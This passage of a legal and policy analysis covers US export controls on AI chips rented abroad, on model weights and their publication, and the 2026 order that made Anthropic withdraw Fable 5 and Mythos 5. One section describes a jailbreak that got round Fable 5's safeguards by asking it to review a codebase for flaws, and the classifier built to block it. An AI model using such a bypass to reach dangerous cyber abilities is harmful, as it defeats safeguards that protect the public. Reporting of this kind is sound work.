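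The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### What 12 million TPP can train

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide at most 757 of them under the limit. For Nvidia's newer chips, the maximum is 333 B200s or 222 B300s, based on the TPP figures in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the chips' speed, so the size of the largest run under the limit is

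$$C = \frac{A}{b} \times 10^{12} \times U \times T$$

where *A* is the aggregate TPP, *b* is the bit length of the operations, and *U* and *T* are utilisation and time in seconds, as before. With 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at peak. At 40% utilisation it is 3 × 10^17, and over 90 days it adds up to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 and old by now, gives an idea of how much training that allows. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, calculates just as fast. In 90 days, 757 H100s provide 1.64 million chip-hours, or 59% of what DeepSeek used. The whole run would take them about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, which would take more time.

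Developers can do somewhat more computation within the limit by using shorter numbers. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and both speeds give the same TPP. A developer that trains entirely in 8 bits could do up to 4.7 × 10^24 operations in the same 90 days. Real gains are smaller, because some of the arithmetic needs more precision and chips running at the higher speed sit idle more often until data arrives. DeepSeek already did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, so its chip-hours include this saving.

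Larger runs would take too long on this amount of compute. With 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation, a run the size of GPT-5 would take seven years, and one the size of Grok 4 would take 53. An executive who has only the 757 unlicensed chips can plan to reproduce a good model from 2024, but not to compete with the best models of 2026.

However, the developer can rent from more than one data centre. With 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, it would have 7,500 chips. It could not legally join them into one cluster for a large training run, but it could test ten designs at once or use the chips to generate training data. The limit therefore restricts a single large run much more than the research that comes before it.

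BIS also applies a second test, which it derives from the 2023 wording. It now interprets "for an entity" to cover a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. The two tests catch different customers:

| Size of the data centre | Chips that one Chinese company rents | Over the 50% test? | Over the 12 million TPP limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
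| 1,000 H100s | 600 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,900 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 | No | No |

The second row shows how much stricter the new limit is. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 10,000 chips could follow this advice and still rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese developer, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

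### Megaspeed and training abroad

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, according to a joint statement that Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected its premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

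It is unclear how much the "no sell" list achieved. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised BIS over the headquarters test, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. The joint statement addressed neither point.

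On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List of foreign companies. Anyone supplying a listed company with specified items under the EAR needs a licence. For these seven firms, the requirement covers every item under the EAR, and BIS will refuse licences by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that they had diverted any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four other agencies had wanted the listing for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce.

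McGuire argued that the listing would do almost nothing, because BIS had left out a designation that extends Entity List restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This is convincing for the most powerful chips but leaves open whether Megaspeed can still get weaker ones.

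The case involves two activities that the law treated differently. Diversion means moving chips to someone who is not allowed to have them, and BIS had always prohibited it. Renting out chips that stay in Malaysia was Megaspeed's ordinary business, and the government had not clearly forbidden it before November 2026. The joint statement did not specify which provisions Megaspeed may have broken. The investigation is therefore good evidence that BIS can be slow to act on a suspected violation, but weak evidence about how much Chinese training took place in rented data centres.

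In a letter of 15 November to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk. She accused the department of leaving this route open despite warnings. Her letter relies on press reports and gives no figures for the size of the training runs. But the claim is plausible, since both companies wanted more chips than they could get at home and using overseas data centres looked lawful.

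Plans for new data centres suggest that this business was growing. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian site called A201 was due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, and that a large Chinese technology company was expected to use it (summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). At a deliberately high price of $100,000 a chip, $200 million would buy 2,000 chips. The limit for B300s is 222, so the supplier would need a licence if the Chinese company used even an eighth of such a site, or 250 chips.

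### Cost, authority and enforcement

The first objection to the rule is cost. A company selling a few racks of servers must now find out who rents capacity from the buyer and who owns those customers. Holland & Knight expect a significant burden on everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. The limit is also low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice what this rule allows. Some data centres may turn away all Chinese customers. Others may buy Chinese chips, in which case Nvidia would lose sales and the training would continue.

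Supporters can answer that much of this burden is intended. A data centre that refuses a Chinese developer because the paperwork is too much trouble has done what BIS wanted. The rule also allows many ordinary uses. A Chinese retailer, for example, can rent a few hundred chips, or more if they are for product recommendations. The risk that data centres will buy Chinese chips is harder to dismiss, though it depends on whether Chinese manufacturers have chips to spare.

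Another objection concerns BIS's authority. ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of items, but no item has to move when a customer logs in to a server. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. This argument is reasonable for new shipments, because BIS has long attached conditions to how buyers will use an item. It is weaker when a foreign operator accepts a new customer, because BIS has to call that a transfer even though the chips stay with the same operator in the same place. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

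BIS has sharpened the dispute by claiming that its reading of "for an entity" has been correct since 2023, and it asks companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. That seems unfair to a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services. Such reliance would also complicate a criminal case, because prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. Civil penalties don't require that proof, so exporters with old contracts could still face them.

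Enforcement may be the biggest difficulty. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Atlantic. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the Commerce Department in 18 months. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents, but even with them it could not inspect every data centre that rents out advanced chips, and counting the chips would not reveal who is using them.

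But BIS can threaten an operator's future supply of chips, so it does not have to catch every violation itself. A data centre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to answer its supplier's questions. BIS has also warned that it may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion. This pressure should work well on large cloud companies that expect to buy chips for years, but it will work much less well on a shell company set up to buy one batch, rent it out and disappear.

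### The four questions for rented compute

The duty falls on the companies that sell the chips and on the data centres that rent them out. A Chinese developer has to disclose its ownership to get a large amount of computing power, but it doesn't apply for the licence or promise anything about what it will train. The controls affect American executives even less, because their companies can rent freely at home, and in the five countries a US headquarters exempts the data centre from the new destination licence. An American developer that serves Chinese companies from a foreign data centre may face questions about those customers. That could change where it runs a model, but it probably wouldn't affect whether it trains one.

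Surprisingly, a Chinese developer training a commercial model could instead rent chips in the United States, because the new control covers only data centres abroad, as the National Law Review points out. The cloud company would be within easy reach of US prosecutors, and other laws still apply to work for the Chinese military. The developer could also buy chips under licence. BIS approved 75,000 for Alibaba, about a hundred times the number of H100s allowed under the rental limit. But while Beijing held up those imports, a Chinese executive who also could not rent enough chips abroad may have had to give up a large training run.

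BIS gets early notice if a supplier applies for a licence, and it gets monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in the five countries. Neither lets BIS see in real time what customers are running. Whether cloud providers should have to report large training runs is a separate question. In the Megaspeed case, 17 months passed between Nvidia's "no sell" decision and the Entity List designation, enough time for a developer to finish five 90-day training runs.

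A seller that breaks the rule risks penalties, and a data centre risks losing access to new chips. The developer loses its rented servers, possibly in the middle of a training run, which can be expensive. But developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, so the executive who ordered the run can download the latest copy and continue on other chips.

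## Restricting the transfer and publication of model weights

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The file fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

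Export law distinguishes between sending weights abroad, letting foreign staff handle them and publishing them.

A licence requirement can stop a US developer from sending a copy of a model's weights to a data centre in Brazil to serve users there. But the developer can still train the model and serve those users over the internet from Texas, so the control mainly affects where the weights are stored.

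The deemed export rule applies when foreign staff handle controlled weights inside the United States. It would change a developer's decision about training only if the developer couldn't staff the run without foreign researchers.

The EAR do not generally require developers to get permission before publishing weights, because they exclude published technology and software. Such a requirement would let the government stop a release, which would bind a decision-maker more directly than the other two controls.

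### The only listed control on weights

The United States has put model weights on its export control list only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of capability. It chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

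The rule included a method for counting operations. A simple network layer with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to process one item of training data, and another 4*N* to work out how to adjust the weights. For *D* items, the total is

$$C = 6ND$$

Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training computation. A model of this kind trained on the same data would have needed almost 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

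Developers also had to count some of the computing behind synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from one model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of them use answers from its own closed model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the control applies even though neither training run reached the limit alone. Without this provision, a developer could have exported much of a large model's ability inside a smaller one.

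BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Independent researchers could study the models' safety, for example, and small companies could build specialised products such as translation software. The exemption also covered models that others derived from published weights, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

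BIS also wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody has much reason to steal something worse than what they can get for free. But the legal text measured this by training operations, exempting a closed model if it took fewer than someone would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. That number may be small, since DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with only 4.2 × 10^24 operations. BIS specified that the number should not fall as methods improved, but even Llama 3.1's total was well below 10^26, the threshold for needing a licence. On a literal reading, the exemption would have covered only models that already needed no licence.

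The table applies the rule to Epoch's estimates, two of which are speculative.

| Model | Training operations | Weights | Covered by ECCN 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Open | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Closed | Only if synthetic data took the total to 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Closed | Yes |
| An open-weight model the size of Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Open | No |

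Whether a company could receive covered weights depended mainly on where it was headquartered. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence. These companies could also store the weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. BIS would normally have refused a licence for recipients headquartered elsewhere. So a developer could have put a covered model in Microsoft's data centre in Brazil, but probably couldn't have sent it to a Brazilian bank. The bank could still have used the model through an API, because the rule did not restrict API access.

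The rule hardly affected foreign staff. Its licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the partner countries, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at OpenAI could therefore have worked on a covered model without a licence.

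BIS also worried about foreign companies training models inside the United States. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes the case BIS had in mind, in which a foreign company's US subsidiary trains a model with an American cloud provider, receives the weights and might then send them to its parent. BIS therefore added a "red flag", a warning sign that a company should investigate. If a customer's parent was based outside the United States and the partner countries, a cloud provider helping to train a covered model was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding and abetting a violation. The customer could still train any model if it kept the weights in the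 United States.

### Non-enforcement and removal

Exporters were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that BIS promised a replacement. In practice, no developer had to get a licence under ECCN 4E091.

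The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If so, the agency had to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect, and Congress could then disapprove it. The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun to rescind the Diffusion Rule, and that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement.

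In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO accepted the first point, that the planned rescission was not yet final. It rejected the second because the non-enforcement policy already applied to every company under the Diffusion Rule, and Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the policy to Congress.

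After this decision, a developer who wanted to send weights abroad still legally needed a licence. But the decision did not make BIS enforce that requirement, and BIS had promised to ignore breaches of it.

The rule on remote access to chips resolved this on 19 November 2026 by removing ECCN 4E091. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the control on models trained abroad with US chips, the licence exception for recipients in partner countries and the approval scheme for data centres. The security conditions for storing weights abroad had depended on the exception and the scheme.

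The removal of this control makes renting chips in the United States more attractive to a Chinese developer. Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer would have needed a licence to send home the weights of a covered closed model, and BIS would probably have refused. Now the developer needs a licence only if another control applies.

### The powers that remain

Unpublished weights from the United States fall under the EAR, although no entry on the control list names them. Exporters need licences for unlisted items when the destination, use or recipient is forbidden. For example, a developer can't freely send unpublished weights to Iran or to a foreign military-intelligence agency. The Entity List also applies, so an American developer would need a licence to send even a small closed model to Megaspeed.

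BIS can also put model weights back on the control list or send a developer an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, when the dispute over whether API access counts as an export became urgent.

The president has separate emergency powers to block dealings with foreign parties. But the main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has an exception for "informational materials", and a developer could argue that weights qualify.

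Most of these powers depend on who receives the weights or where they go. A developer that keeps its weights in its home country and restricts access to them can usually train the model without any of these powers affecting it.

### Why publication escapes the controls

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software is "published" when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. A developer that would need a licence to send its weights to Megaspeed can therefore post them on such a site without one, and Megaspeed can download them there. Some models that people call open may not count as published, because their terms limit who can redistribute them.

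The Diffusion Rule kept this exclusion, although BIS warned that a single diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent access to an advanced model's full capabilities. That danger remains when a developer deliberately releases the weights. BIS's better argument for the exclusion was that open-weight models were not yet as powerful as the best closed ones. This was a judgement about the models of January 2025, and BIS left room to reconsider it.

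Once a developer has published weights, it can't get them back. If 1,000 people downloaded the files before officials ordered the developer to remove them, the officials would still have to find 1,000 copies and anything made from them. Meta had this problem in 2023 after it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove them from circulation.

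A control on publication therefore has to work before the developer uploads the file. BIS could try to do this by narrowing its definition of published material, as it has done for some encryption software and some computer files used to make guns. Developers would then need permission to release weights. The US government tried this with encryption in the 1990s.

### Encryption and free speech

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. He released it free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years over possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation,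 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not require a licence to export books, and readers abroad could scan the pages.

The investigation put personal pressure on the man who had decided to release PGP, but it came after the release, and the program kept spreading.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that having to get the government's permission before speaking was a prior restraint, which US courts rarely allow.

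Bernstein won in a federal district court and then, in 1999, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit court of appeals, by two votes to one. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption licensing. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and no firm deadline for a final answer, and that applicants had no proper access to a court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion is therefore not binding.

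Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. It also said that how strictly the government could regulate the code depended partly on what the code could do.

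From January 2000, authors could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government, but the government kept its legal theory. In the control list as amended in 2025, BIS still said that it controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", and expressly not because of its informational value.

### How far the analogy holds for weights

Supporters of open release can argue that publishing weights also communicates research, because other scientists can use the weights to check a developer's claims and study how the model works. If BIS could refuse permission indefinitely, with no appeal to a court, it would have the kind of discretion that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected. Applying the Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial to publication would have made the problem worse.

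The main difficulty is that Junger won largely because people write source code for other people to read, whereas training produces weights automatically, and even specialists understand only part of what they do. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code and doubted that most software was expressive. A court might therefore treat weights more like a compiled program, which a computer can run but few people can read.

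Even if weights count as speech, a court could uphold a narrow rule aimed at what they do. The Second Circuit took this approach in 2001 with DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order forbidding a website to post it.

Printing mattered in the encryption disputes because it exposed an awkward distinction between a book and a disk. Printing wouldn't help much with a large model, because a trillion one-byte weights would fill about 1.3 million volumes, at two characters per weight, 3,000 characters per page and 500 pages per volume.

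A licence rule for frontier models alone would also affect different people. Bernstein was a student who had written a short program, whereas frontier models come from companies with thousands of chips. The rule would burden few individuals, and officials would know whom to watch. But people can adapt a published model with much less computing power. If the rule covered their versions too, students and hobbyists would again need permission to publish.

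Critics of the encryption controls also pointed out that foreigners could write strong encryption themselves. The same objection applies to model weights as long as Chinese developers, whom US licensing can't stop, publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The objection would be much weaker if a US developer were about to publish a model far ahead of every open one. The government would then have its best case in court, especially if the licensing rule had clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a judge. The encryption cases suggest that an open-ended licence requirement would be much harder to defend.

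### Theft and distillation

A spy or hacker may also steal a model's weights. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions, which AGORA reproduces, included a requirement that companies relying on them limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. Stricter requirements applied if someone could extract the weights within six months. Extracting a one-terabyte model in that time requires a transfer rate of only about 63 kilobytes a second, and a home broadband line can be a hundred times faster. Developers still have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but these export conditions no longer require them to.

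Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, so controls on moving them can't prevent it. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, a competitor could buy 10 billion tokens of a model's answers for $150,000 and train its own model on them. The Diffusion Rule addressed distillation on paper, through its provision on synthetic data. If a Chinese developer had distilled a large closed model while training on restricted US chips, its own model could have fallen under ECCN 4E091, even if the training run was small. But BIS would have had to prove where the data came from, and the developer could have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights.

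### The four questions for weights

A licence requirement on weights usually falls on the developer, because the developer exports them. It is therefore closer to the decision-makers than a control on chip sellers or data centres. But the duty belongs to the company and begins only when someone wants to transfer a model, so executives can approve the training run without a licence. Since ECCN 4E091 was removed, developers have needed a licence only for certain recipients, uses and destinations, or when BIS sends them a letter requiring one.

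An executive who can't send weights abroad can keep them at home and sell API access, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic already distribute their best models. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could also lawfully avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence, but an executive who already wanted to publish didn't need one.

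BIS learns about a transfer in advance if the developer applies for a licence. If the developer doesn't apply, BIS may never find out, since the weights can cross a border in minutes without passing through customs. Publication is easy to notice, but by the time BIS notices it, people have started downloading the weights.

A person who knowingly sends closed weights to a forbidden recipient without a licence risks prosecution, as a chip smuggler does. But if the same person has the authority to publish the weights and does so, the export rules impose no penalty, even if the forbidden recipient then downloads them.

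## Ordering a developer to withhold a model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A US developer can avoid most controls on model weights by keeping the weights in the United States and selling API access. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed that option for Anthropic by sending it an is-informed letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

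### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The NSA's director would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China, according to the think tank R Street.

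Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release AI models. R Street argues that the June letter imposed the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. That argument goes too far legally, because section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including BIS's power to send is-informed letters. But a developer reading the order on 2 June had good reason to think that the government would not force it to withdraw a model.

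Anthropic released both models on 9 June, well before the framework was due. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

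Then officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government sent the letter because it had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to the Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted, "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individually validated licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. It is hardly practical to admit millions of users by applying for licences. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

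Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans who needed no licence. Its other models stayed online. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but a source close to the company told Fox Business that the 90-minute deadline came from the earlier telephone request. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

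### The exemption and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. (The law firm Mayer Brown says this was one week after the first letter, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.) Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the second letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

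Under the first letter, a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to work on either model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that this might keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The second letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed institutions, but only for Mythos 5.

| Who wants access | Licence for either model from 12 June? | Licence for Mythos 5 from 26 June? | Licence for Fable 5 from 26 June? |
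|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen or permanent resident in the United States | No | No | No |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| A foreign employee of a listed institution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any other foreign national | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Read literally, the second letter let a foreign engineer work on the version with fewer safeguards but not on the safer one. The rule made little sense as a security measure and lasted only four days. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown again and removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

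In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the letter for setting no criteria for that decision and offering no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since its lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order.

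Lutnick addressed all three letters to named executives, but the duty to get a licence fell on Anthropic as the exporter. Like anyone else, Amodei and Brown would have risked prosecution if they had knowingly helped to break export law. Spencer Fane interprets the switch from Amodei to Brown as a way around the administration's bad relations with Amodei, which seems plausible, but the switch didn't change what the company had to do.

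### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials made the broader claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5.

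Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak, according to the company. Anthropic added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens a wide range of forbidden abilities.

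On 30 June, Anthropic also conceded that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But at least eight other models could write the same code, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a stake in the result. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position, and the administration did not publish its technical evidence. The demonstration that alarmed officials probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But officials could reasonably worry that the technique might unlock more, and a comparison based on one set of vulnerabilities can't rule that out.

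The sides also disagree about the telephone calls. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that they never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in the first call.

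Officials may have had another reason to act. Semafor reported that they were worried about Mythos partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relies on one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

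To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The order changed the product as well as its release date, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

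Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government could use. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the first standard but almost irrelevant under the second. Supporters of the second can argue that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But many frontier models can find software flaws, and applying the second standard consistently would have meant restricting several of them. The administration never said publicly which standard it had used.

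### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

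The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadian lawyers and Danish students. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online, so a control limited to a few nationalities would be easy to evade. That is a fair practical point, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a foreign spy might want.

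Both powers apply only to exports, and whether there was an export depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers and access to the model.

Export controls apply most easily to the weights, because letting foreign staff handle them is probably a deemed export. But a control on weights alone would have restricted those employees, while Anthropic's customers could have kept using the models.

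It is harder to say whether the EAR cover the models' answers. The EAR define technology partly as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might qualify, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. But this theory supports a control on particular answers, and a ban on all foreign access also blocks harmless uses, such as translating a menu. To defend the ban on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models and not their answers.

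The remaining possibility is that access itself counts as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Fable's users don't see the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. The agency's 2009 advice on cloud computing and two opinions from 2011 and 2014 also count against the letter. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent it. Many House members apparently also thought that remote use was not covered, since they had passed the Remote Access Security Act.

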